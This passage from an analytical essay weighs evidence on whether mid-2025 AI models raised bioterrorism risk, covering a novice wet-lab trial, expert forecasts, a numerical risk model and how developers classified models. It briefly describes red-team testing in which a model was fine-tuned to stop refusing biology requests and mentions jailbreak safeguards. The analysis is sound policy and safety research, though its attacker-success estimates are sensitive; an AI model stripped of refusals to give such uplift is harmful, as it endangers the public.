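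The prepared laboratory raised success in both groups, so the trial may have either overstated or understated uplift. If models are most useful for choosing an approach, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, the trial left out the stages where they would have made the most difference. Anthropic's planning trial covered acquisition and found a larger effect, though it assessed only plans, not laboratory work. If the hardest part is manual work at the bench, a real project would involve more of it than the trial did, and models might help less.

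Other features of the design probably limited participants' performance. The 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, compared with the year allowed in Anthropic's threshold, and Active Site did not let participants study at home. The participants were also mostly students earning an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the trial, rather than the persistent novices OpenAI's experts worried about. They were fairly motivated, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but a committed attacker might work much longer and seek help from other people.

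With more time, more people in both groups would probably have finished. The gap might have widened, because people with models had got further through the steps, or it might have closed as the internet group caught up. The trial lasted eight weeks, so its results can't show which would have happened.

The trial also provides little evidence about people with more laboratory experience. Active Site excluded anyone with more than a few weeks of relevant practice, while OpenAI's experts expected graduate students and researchers from other fields to benefit most. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of using models on the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants had very little such experience.

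More than half of the novices in the internet group grew cells without a teacher or a model, and five completed all three core tasks. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, at least for some techniques. But it does not support their claim that models greatly increase the danger, because these five people succeeded without them. Most participants in both groups also failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus, so the barrier remained.

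I think the trial is the best available evidence on whether the models of mid-2025 gave novices substantial practical help, and it suggests a modest benefit at most for bench work. It can't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions, because when they made their decisions, the evidence from human participants consisted of an old planning exercise, a few small or short studies, and the companies' own tests.

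### Models released since the trial

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. They noted that newer systems built for biology make fewer of the kinds of mistakes in analysing DNA sequences and writing protocols that had held their participants back. People are also likely to become better at using models.

As of October 2026, no published wet-lab trial appears to have tested novices using any of the models released that year. These include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out shortly before Hong and colleagues published their results, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and later models.

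## Forecasts by biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters

The risk of an attack depends partly on how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they can get the materials and whether anyone stops them. No laboratory trial can measure all of these factors, so researchers have asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters to judge the overall risk. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

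### A survey taken before the decisions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) as the largest study of expert opinion on this question. FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, which saw the results before publication, so they gave their views before all three decisions and before OpenAI released o3.

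Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, and the rest knew one of the two. FRI recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks, a consortium of engineering biologists and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops probably worry about the subject more than most biologists. The superforecasters provide a partial check on this, since FRI invited them for their record of forecasting on geopolitical questions.

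All participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each assuming that a language model had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the virology troubleshooting test. That result is harder to reach than the average score of individual virologists, which Anthropic used as its limit.

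The second kind of estimate is a conditional forecast. Let *E* be the epidemic in 2028 and *C* the model's success on VCT by early 2026. The conditional forecast, P(*E* | *C*), is the probability of the epidemic if *C* comes true. It is related to the ordinary forecast, P(*E*), as follows:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*E* | not *C*)

The median expert put P(*E*) at 0.3% and P(*E* | *C*) at 1.5%, five times as high. Forecasts rose by similar amounts when they assumed several other capabilities instead. The two estimates are consistent only if *C* has at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most respondents did not expect *C* until after 2030, so their forecast of P(*E*) mostly reflected a world in which models still performed worse than the best virologists in 2028.

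FRI described the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. A later account of the full study gives the superforecasters' medians as 0.38% without the condition and 0.7% with it, so their estimate less than doubled, while the experts' rose fivefold.

Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Parry and colleagues report that when FRI later put nearly the same question to another panel, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. That is far larger than the change in risk the median expert expected from a better model.

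### What safeguards might achieve

FRI also asked how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. In that scenario, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. By this estimate, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

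This gives a rough value for *s*, the share of the harm that new protections would prevent. But Anthropic and OpenAI could provide only part of that protection. Neither could keep another developer's weights private or make a DNA supplier screen its orders. TIME noted that the law did not require this screening when the study came out. For ASL-3 or OpenAI's safeguards alone, *s* must therefore have been lower than nine tenths.

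### Whether the 1.5% already applies

After the survey, FRI and SecureBio compared models with teams of virologists and found that o3 matched the best team. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed and at least five years before most respondents had expected a model to do this well. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long questions about creating a biological threat. Most experts had expected models to gain the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

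Part of this error came from misjudging models that already existed. OpenAI's o1, which beat most virologists on VCT, was already available when the survey began in December 2024. SecureBio had not yet published any VCT results, so most respondents could not have known how good existing models were.

TIME reported the study under a headline suggesting that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The reasoning behind that headline has three steps:

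1. The median expert thought that if a model matched the top team by early 2026, the risk in 2028 would be 1.5%.
2. A model matched the top team in April 2025.
3. The median expert should therefore now put the risk in 2028 at 1.5%.

The third step follows only if the expert has learned nothing else that matters. An expert who hears about o3 also learns which model met the condition, how early it did, and what else that model can and can't do. If *K* stands for this extra information, the relevant probability is P(*E* | *C* and *K*), which nobody gave in the survey.

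Some of the extra information would lower the estimate. A respondent who expected this result after 2030 may have imagined a much more capable system than o3, one that could guide a beginner through every stage of the work. Learning that an ordinary chatbot had already passed could equally persuade them that chatbots were more dangerous than they had thought or that the test was a poorer sign of danger.

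Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts the yearly risk at 1.8% if models give novices real practical help and at 0.3% if they don't. If the expert is 80% sure that a model able to match the top team would give such help, the conditional forecast is

0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%

If the expert then learns that the model is o3, and is now only 30% sure, the same calculation gives 0.75%. The two forecasts are consistent, because the test result turned out to mean less than the expert had assumed.

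Respondents may have read too much into VCT. The median expert gave a higher risk for a model that matched virologists on a written test (1.5%) than for AI that had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus (1.25%). With 46 experts, the small difference between the medians may be due to chance, but the influenza scenario is much more direct evidence of danger, so it's hard to explain why its estimate wasn't clearly higher.

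Other information would raise the estimate. If models reached this level years earlier than expected, they would probably be much more capable still by 2028. Part of the 1.5% may have reflected an expectation of faster progress rather than the harm that a model with o3's abilities could do. That part of the forecast is still relevant, but to o3's successors.

The 1.5% forecast also should not be dismissed too quickly. People often decide that a test was never important once a machine has passed it, and asking for a forecast beforehand guards against this. Anyone who now thinks VCT means little should be able to explain why so many specialists thought otherwise before they knew the result. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, made the more modest claim to TIME that near-term AI capabilities could "meaningfully increase" the risk. The study supports that claim better than it supports any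 particular multiple.

FRI planned to survey the same experts again. Its later panel was a different one, but it gave its forecasts after the o3 result was public. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. It should have been much higher if respondents had accepted both the 1.5% and the news about o3. This suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates fivefold when the condition came true. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some respondents may not have heard about o3, and others may have assumed that safeguards would keep the risk low.

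Events in 2028 won't settle the question either. Forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% imply a 99.7% and a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic, so a year without an epidemic would hardly favour one forecast over the other.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The later survey also asked for a forecast that could be checked within months. In August 2025, Active Site told FRI about its trial of novices in a wet lab. FRI then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

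| | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do and how much the models would help.

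The virologists' main mistake was overestimating the novices. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet, over four times the actual share. Virologists do this work every day and may have forgotten how long it took them to learn. If so, they underrated tacit knowledge, contrary to Brent and McKelvey's view that people overrate it.

However, the virologists expected the least from the models relative to their own forecast for the internet group. Their implied ratio of 1.3 is very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the three core tasks, but this may be luck, as there were only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the virologists and everyone else, or between the superforecasters and the two expert groups combined. They also resampled the answers, and in a little over three quarters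 of the samples the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. This is weak evidence that superforecasters generally judge laboratory skill better than virologists do.

The forecast was also limited to three tasks in a well-stocked laboratory and did not cover weapons. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. They described many obstacles, and she came away thinking that near-term AI might change the situation less than headlines suggest. Someone could agree with these professionals and still expect, as the virologists did, that many novices would manage the three tasks.

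### How the trial changed the risk estimates

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This change is small given that the result surprised most of the panel, but there are sensible reasons for it. FRI counted accidental laboratory releases as human-caused, and the trial has little bearing on those. The trial also tested 2025 models, while the question was about 2028. The trial's result was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

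Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who did best on 12 questions, mostly about the trial, whose answers were known. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, which was somewhat lower than the full panel's estimate but still not negligible.

FRI then asked the panel to forecast the risk if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast for 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the group with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. In the 25% case, FRI specified that 5% of the internet group would succeed, making the uplift fivefold.

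Anthropic's upper limit for uplift was also fivefold. The panel's answers suggest that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by 0.4 percentage points, adding at least 400 expected deaths a year. This would only about double the overall risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than success in the laboratory.

The 1.3% figure is also close to the 1.25% from the first survey, when experts imagined that half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The panels and tasks were different, although most of the second panel thought that success in the trial would correlate closely with the ability to construct influenza virus. Forecasters seem to have a fairly stable view of what widespread practical success would mean. That view is a better basis for judgment than the forecast tied to VCT, because it depends less on guessing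 what a test score implies. In mid-2025, practical success was still at the bottom of the scale, at about 5%.

After seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of a group with access to AI models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. The respondents had seen one another's forecasts and may have stayed close to the one result they had, so their close agreement is less reassuring. Respondents in the first survey had also expected slow progress and were wrong about VCT by at least five years.

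### Forecasts of the thresholds

Two other forecasts were about the companies' thresholds rather than the risk of an epidemic. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, described a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a model had reached High or above on CBRN before safeguards. The median answer was 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

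Most respondents had some experience in AI, and as a group they expected very fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even so, the typical respondent thought OpenAI would probably not report a High risk level in 2025.

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the framework the question referred to, but the final analysis counted the answer as yes. Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were wrong mainly because they had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The outcome alone doesn't show this, because OpenAI's classifications were precautionary. A forecaster could have judged the models' abilities correctly and still been wrong about when OpenAI would act.

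The definition had also changed. Under the old framework, a High model had to enable anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat, or enable an expert to develop a new one. Under the new definition, the model only has to meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, which is probably an easier condition to meet.

The other forecast came from an individual who reviewed both companies' published tests after GPT-5's release. This person forecast the capability itself, giving late 2025 as the median date for models that could substantially help novices, a level they equated with both CBRN-3 and High. They thought the models available at the time were slightly below that level but no more than a few months from reaching it.

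They also thought models had already passed a different level, at which AI helps experts make known weapons. They read the VCT result more carefully than TIME did, treating it as a sign of this level and looking to experiments with people for signs of help to novices.

This forecast adds little independent evidence because it relied heavily on the companies' own tests and statements. If it was right, though, both companies introduced their protections a few months before they were strictly necessary, which is appropriate for a precaution. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, so it can't show whether models reached that level by the end of the year.

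### What the forecasts imply about the timing

FRI published its findings in July 2025, so Anthropic could not have relied on the published findings in May, but OpenAI could have used them by the time it released GPT-5. They supported OpenAI's decision, because specialists had linked a certain test result to a large increase in risk, and o3, which did at least as well as GPT-5 on VCT, had already achieved that result. The same reasoning would have applied to o3 in April if anyone had then connected the specialists' view with o3's result.

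The experts' dates would have been a poor guide for either company. A developer that planned its safeguards around them might not have had protections ready until about 2030, years after its models had matched the best virologists on VCT. This supports Anthropic's argument for having protections in place before it needed them, and both companies' decision to act on tests of their models instead of waiting for a date that specialists agreed on.

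The forecasters' overestimate of practical help is a reason to lower estimates of how dangerous the mid-2025 models were. It matters less for judging the companies' decisions, because nobody knew the trial's result when they made them. Even after the last of the three releases, the median forecaster expected models to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, a larger effect than either company had claimed.

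Forecasters had expected a model that could match the best virologists to arrive later than it did and to be very dangerous, but it gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. These two errors partly cancelled out, which may be why the median estimate of the overall risk changed so little, from 0.3% in early 2025 to 0.2% once the trial's result was known. Even a 0.2% annual risk means at least 200 expected deaths a year, though the surveys can't show how many would be due to AI.

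## Numerical models of bioterrorism risk built outside the companies

Someone who builds a numerical model has to estimate the effects of attackers' motives, skill and luck separately, so critics can see which estimate they disagree with. A forecaster can put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% without explaining how much of that depends on each factor.

Such a model also covers what a biological risk threshold leaves out: how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how often they would fail for reasons other than poor scientific advice, and how many people would die if they succeeded. Suppose AI gave 100,000 more people the ability to make a dangerous virus. The same increase in capability would lead to one extra attempt every ten years if one in a million of them tried each year, but 100 a year if one in a thousand did.

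### Six factors multiplied together

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for more precise models of how AI raises the risk of physical harm. Righetti (2025) built one in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He cites papers from as late as October 2025, so neither company could have read the final version before making its decisions.

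The model covers only "lone wolf" attacks, by one to five people not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An attack counts as an epidemic if an engineered virus spreads and kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose this scenario because epidemics can kill far more people than most biological attacks, and lone attackers are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to improve their chances. He left out states, larger groups and anthrax, so he regards his results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

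The model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| *L*: share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Expert surveys, error rates in other skilled work |
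| *O*: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Past terrorist plots and other crimes, an expert survey |
| *R*: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million | Past cases, rates of other rare violence |
| *E*: chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private conversations with experts |
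| *D*: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | The history of natural epidemics |

Only *A* and *D* rest mainly on data, and even *D* depends on the assumption that a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one. Righetti rated the evidence for *O* as medium and for *L*, *R* and *E* as low.

For *L*, he used an earlier panel's estimate that novices have a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%, along with answers from FRI's first survey, which implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. These figures depend heavily on persistence. He assumes that about half of attackers give up each time the effort doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would still be working after a year. But the survey answers imply that most of the graduates who succeed would be among that 8%. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who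 would otherwise give up within three to six months.

*R* is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti counted about two past cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic virus if one had been available. He also looked at attempts to assassinate US presidents, mass shootings and the number of people with beliefs that might motivate such an attack. Some survey answers were as high as 100 in a million per year, which he thought unreasonable. Public records may miss most attempts. They show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

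His summary tables label *O* as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the arithmetic works only if *O* is the share who would succeed, which is how his detailed section uses it. That section also gives two values of *O* for novices, 50% in the text and 26% in the table.

### A worked calculation

Without further progress in AI, the number of people who could carry out an attack is *A* × *L* × *O* for each group:

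- Biology PhDs: 150,000 × 20% × 65% = 19,500
- STEM graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% = 52,000
- Other people: 200 million × 0.05% × 26% = 26,000

The total is 97,500, close to the 89,000 that Righetti reports. Multiplying each group by its own *R* and adding the results gives 0.0077 attacks a year, or about one every 130 years. One in five attacks would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, which matches his published figure. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is an average of about 3,800 deaths a year.

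Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of these attacks, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. They are more likely to succeed, and Righetti also assumes that they are ten times as likely as other graduates to attempt an attack.

That assumption is very uncertain. His 90% range for *R* among PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 in a million. With everything else unchanged, the result falls from 3,800 deaths a year to 1,200 at the bottom of this range and rises to 30,000 at the top, a 25-fold difference between the two ends.

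Righetti's published figure is 2,000 deaths rather than 3,800. He ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range, and reported the median result. But he calls these figures "expected deaths", and an expected value is a mean. In a distribution with a long upper tail, the mean can be much higher than the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, as he assumes for several of the inputs,

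mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of yearly deaths. His range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies a σ of about 1.7, which makes the mean about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. Anyone weighing the cost of protections against the average harm they prevent should use the mean, so his headline figures may understate the case for protections. He warned his own reviewers that rare, very large epidemics might account for most of the expected damage.

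### How much AI adds

The main AI scenario combines two results. In the first, a controlled trial shows that AI lets an extra 10% of STEM graduates make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's planning exercise, where teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

Righetti estimates that this would raise the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The risk rises by a smaller factor than the number of people because most of the newly capable people are less likely than PhDs to try.

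About two thirds of this increase comes from assumptions about things the trial would not measure. The trial result, a rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, adds about 7,800 deaths a year with the point values in the table. Righetti also assumes that AI would double PhDs' success and raise other people's to 1%, which brings the increase to about 13,000. Finally, he assumes that twice as many non-PhDs would try once they knew that success was more likely, which brings it to about 24,000.

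The scenario's second condition, better attack plans, does not affect the result because Righetti left *O* unchanged. He expected, perhaps rightly, that two effects would cancel out. AI would help with the practical obstacles, but many of the people it enabled to make a virus would be less capable than those who could do so alone.

In a more extreme scenario, AI also helps identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic. The number of capable people stays the same, but Righetti assumes epidemics become more likely and four times as deadly.

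### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft in March and April 2025, before any of the three decisions. They estimated each factor, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and then gave overall estimates, which could differ from that result. The table shows the median of their answers for each percentile.

| Scenario and source | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year, 5th percentile | 50th | 95th |
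|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI progress: Righetti | 0.15% | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 100 | 2,000 | 68,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 58 | 5,000 | 237,000 |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning: Righetti | 1.05% | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.6% | 550 | 8,000 | 250,000 |
| The six experts | 0.6% | 500 | 7,000 | 550,000 |
| AI also helps find new viruses: Righetti | 1.3% | 4,000 | 52,000 | 985,000 |
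| The six experts | 0.8% | 3,000 | 68,000 | 1.1 million |

Righetti concluded that the reviewers' estimates mostly matched his own. They mostly match on the level of risk, given how wide all the ranges are, but less so on the increase due to AI, which matters more for a decision about safeguards. In the main scenario, his median rises by 12,000 deaths a year, the whole group's by 6,000 and the experts' by 2,000. (These are differences between medians, so they may not match any one reviewer's view.) The summary on GovAI's website, in which the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, is closer to the reviewers' estimates than to his.

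The superforecasters gave a higher probability than Righetti that a person would attempt an attack, about three times as high for STEM graduates. Both groups gave people without a science degree a lower chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. They also expected the chance of an epidemic to depend on the attacker's expertise, whereas Righetti used 20% for everyone. Individual reviewers differed from one another far more than the groups did, and some of their 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap.

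This review is a useful check but not an independent one, because the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before giving their estimates. The experts also included people with ties to the companies' tests. Rocco Casagrande works at Deloitte, which graded Anthropic's planning trial, and Jon Laurent works at FutureHouse, which built LAB-Bench. FRI's survey forecast of 0.3% for 2028 is of the same order as Righetti's 0.15%, but it isn't separate confirmation, because Righetti co-authored FRI's study and used its answers to set several of his factors.

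### Objections and other models

The most specific criticism comes from the reviewers. Several doubted that *O* was useful, and one found laboratory and practical success too intertwined to estimate separately. Another could not see how AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Some refused to raise *R* in the AI scenario because they thought doing so was too speculative, which removes the assumption that contributes most to the increase. Righetti responded to such doubts by letting reviewers depart from the formula and putting the model online, where anyone can change the inputs.

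There seems to be no published critique of this model in particular, but broader objections apply to it. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, of a British think tank. They complain that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Righetti accepts that other threats need their own analysis. His narrow scope is reasonable for one model, but a company that relied only on this model could miss a larger danger from organised groups.

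Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* raises the other objection, which is that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year. This is a good reason to doubt any model that predicts frequent attacks, but Righetti's predicts only about one attack of its kind every 130 years. We would expect decades without such an attack at that rate or at a tenth of it, so we can't use the historical record to determine which is closer to the truth.

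It is not clear that anyone else has published a comparable model for general-purpose AI and biology. Righetti found only limited earlier attempts to turn capability results into risk estimates. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* mentions a risk register by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but it covers specialised biological tools rather than models such as Claude or GPT-5.

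### Comparison with the companies' methods

Anthropic has kept its probabilistic model private, and OpenAI gave no risk figure when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Righetti also kept some details private, mainly about *E*, but readers can still replace his figure for *E* and see how the result changes.

His inputs give a rough idea of what Anthropic's two uplift limits might mean. If AI multiplied STEM graduates' actual success in the laboratory by 2.8 and nothing else changed, the point values would give about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and a multiplier of 5 would give about 3,100. Anthropic's own model may produce very different numbers.

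The comparison also shows that a ratio means little unless we know how many people would have succeeded without AI. Righetti's threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points. From his 1% baseline, that is an elevenfold improvement, far above Anthropic's upper limit. From the 6.6% success rate of the internet group in Active Site's wet-lab trial, it is only a 2.5-fold improvement, below Anthropic's lower limit.

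### Whether the model supports protections in mid-2025

The models of mid-2025 probably did not meet Righetti's laboratory threshold. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks was a gain of 6.9 percentage points. Righetti's threshold is 10, on harder tasks than the trial used. The trial lasted eight weeks rather than the three months he specified, but if he is right that most attackers give up early, that length is not unrealistic.

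Hong and colleagues estimated that novices' success rate on the three core tasks was 1.32 times as high with AI. If that ratio applied to everyone in the model except the PhDs, AI would add about 300 deaths a year. At a ratio of 2.35, the top of their interval, it would add about 1,200. A ratio of 1.32 would also add about 1,200 if it applied to PhDs too, because they account for most of the risk without AI. The trial tested only novices, so it can't show whether AI would help PhDs that much.

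The companies made their decisions without these results. FRI's median forecaster later expected the trial to show a 15-point gain. It would have been hard to argue in May or August that a 10-point gain was very unlikely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company saw a 20% chance that AI had reached the main scenario, and that its protections would prevent a quarter of the added harm. With Righetti's increase of 12,000 deaths, the protections would save

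20% × 25% × 12,000 = 600 lives a year

He values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so the protections would be worthwhile if they cost less than about $5 billion a year. With the experts' increase of 2,000 deaths, the limit would be about $0.9 billion. He also considers lower values defensible for deaths worldwide, and a value of $3 million per death would cut both limits by about two thirds. He does not estimate what protections cost, but he thinks the risk justifies targeted safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, but not measures that would sacrifice much of AI's benefit to science and medicine.

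The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that one company's protections would prevent a quarter of the harm. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths is for AI in general reaching a certain level of capability, and an attacker needs only one model that will help. If another developer offered an equally capable model without similar safeguards, protecting Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would save far fewer lives, even if the rest of the calculation were accurate.

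## How comparable and later models were classified

Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 all had close rivals in the summer of 2025. Models with similar abilities often received different classifications, even within OpenAI, so the thresholds did not work as a consistent measure of ability.

| Model (2025) | Developer's finding about biology | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | Helps experts plan, "on the cusp" of helping novices | Below High |
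| Claude Opus 4 (May) | Cannot rule out the threshold | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring) | Some added help, but not through every key stage | Below Google's threshold |
| Grok 4 (July) | Better than experts on two benchmarks | No level assigned, filters added |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Slightly better than models "on the cusp" | High as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | Helps with some stages, needs more study | Undecided, protections added as a precaution |
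| gpt-oss-120b (5 August) | Worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests | Below High |
| gpt-5-thinking (7 August) | "Remains on the cusp" | High as a precaution |

### Why OpenAI placed o3 below High

OpenAI placed o3 below High even though the model had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT before its release. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. The High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices, and OpenAI thought its models were only on the cusp of providing it. It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

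This reasoning fits the definition of High, but the tests it relied on did not involve novices either, and their results were mixed. OpenAI found that versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusals seemed able to combine information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, and that this test was becoming too easy to be useful. The most reassuring result was on ProtocolQA, where all but one version of the two models scored below the median expert.

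OpenAI kept using the phrase "on the cusp" as its decisions changed. It used the phrase earlier in the year for deep research, its tool for long online searches, then in April when it placed o3 below High, and again in August when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High. o3 and gpt-5-thinking also had similar scores on most tests, so their different classifications can't have come mainly from a difference in ability.

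A likelier explanation is that OpenAI's protections were further along by August. In April it was still "intensifying" its investment in safeguards, and because it placed o3 below High, its framework did not require a safeguards report. It deployed significant safeguards on o3 anyway. Waiting to apply the High label until the full set of safeguards was ready may have been sensible, but it means the label partly reflected OpenAI's readiness.

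### gpt-oss and the Chinese open-weight models

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download their weights, and OpenAI can't monitor or withdraw the copies. OpenAI therefore trained a private version of the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology, to test what a well-funded attacker might achieve with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version did not reach High.

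*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared this strengthened version with o3 and three leading Chinese open-weight models.

| Compared with | Result for the strengthened gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's tests | One point better on tacit knowledge, worse on the rest |
| o3, four SecureBio benchmarks | Similar on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly better on ProtocolQA, about 3–5 points better on SecureBio's benchmarks |
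| Kimi K2 | Similar on tacit knowledge |
| All three Chinese models | No clear difference on long questions about biological threats, clearly better on TroubleshootingBench |

OpenAI's researchers used o3 as an example of a model below High, so their comparison is only as reassuring as the April decision about o3. SecureBio had also found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3. On its benchmarks, then, the strengthened gpt-oss, o3 and gpt-5-thinking all performed at roughly the same level, but OpenAI treated only gpt-5-thinking as High. (gpt-oss can't process images, which might make it less useful to someone in a laboratory.)

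A High classification had very different consequences for the two August releases. For GPT-5, OpenAI could use the filters and monitoring it had already built for ChatGPT agent. It can't enforce those protections when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, so treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it. The downside of a precaution, *C* in the earlier inequality, was therefore much greater for gpt-oss. A developer can legitimately consider that when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't affect what the model can do.

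OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open models already offered, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave this question more weight than in earlier releases. They concluded that gpt-oss would add little, which matters because an attacker could use one of the other models instead. But if developers compared each release only with rival models, rather than with the framework's fixed 2021 baseline, small gains could add up from one developer to the next.

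The comparison scores the Chinese models but does not classify them. It probably also understates their risk, because the researchers did not strengthen them as they did gpt-oss. Even so, anyone could download a model that scored within a few points of the strengthened gpt-oss, and therefore of o3, on SecureBio's benchmarks. This limits how much protection Anthropic and OpenAI could provide by restricting their own models.

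### Google's alert threshold

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing a safety report. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but Fortune (2025) found a week later that Google still had not published one.

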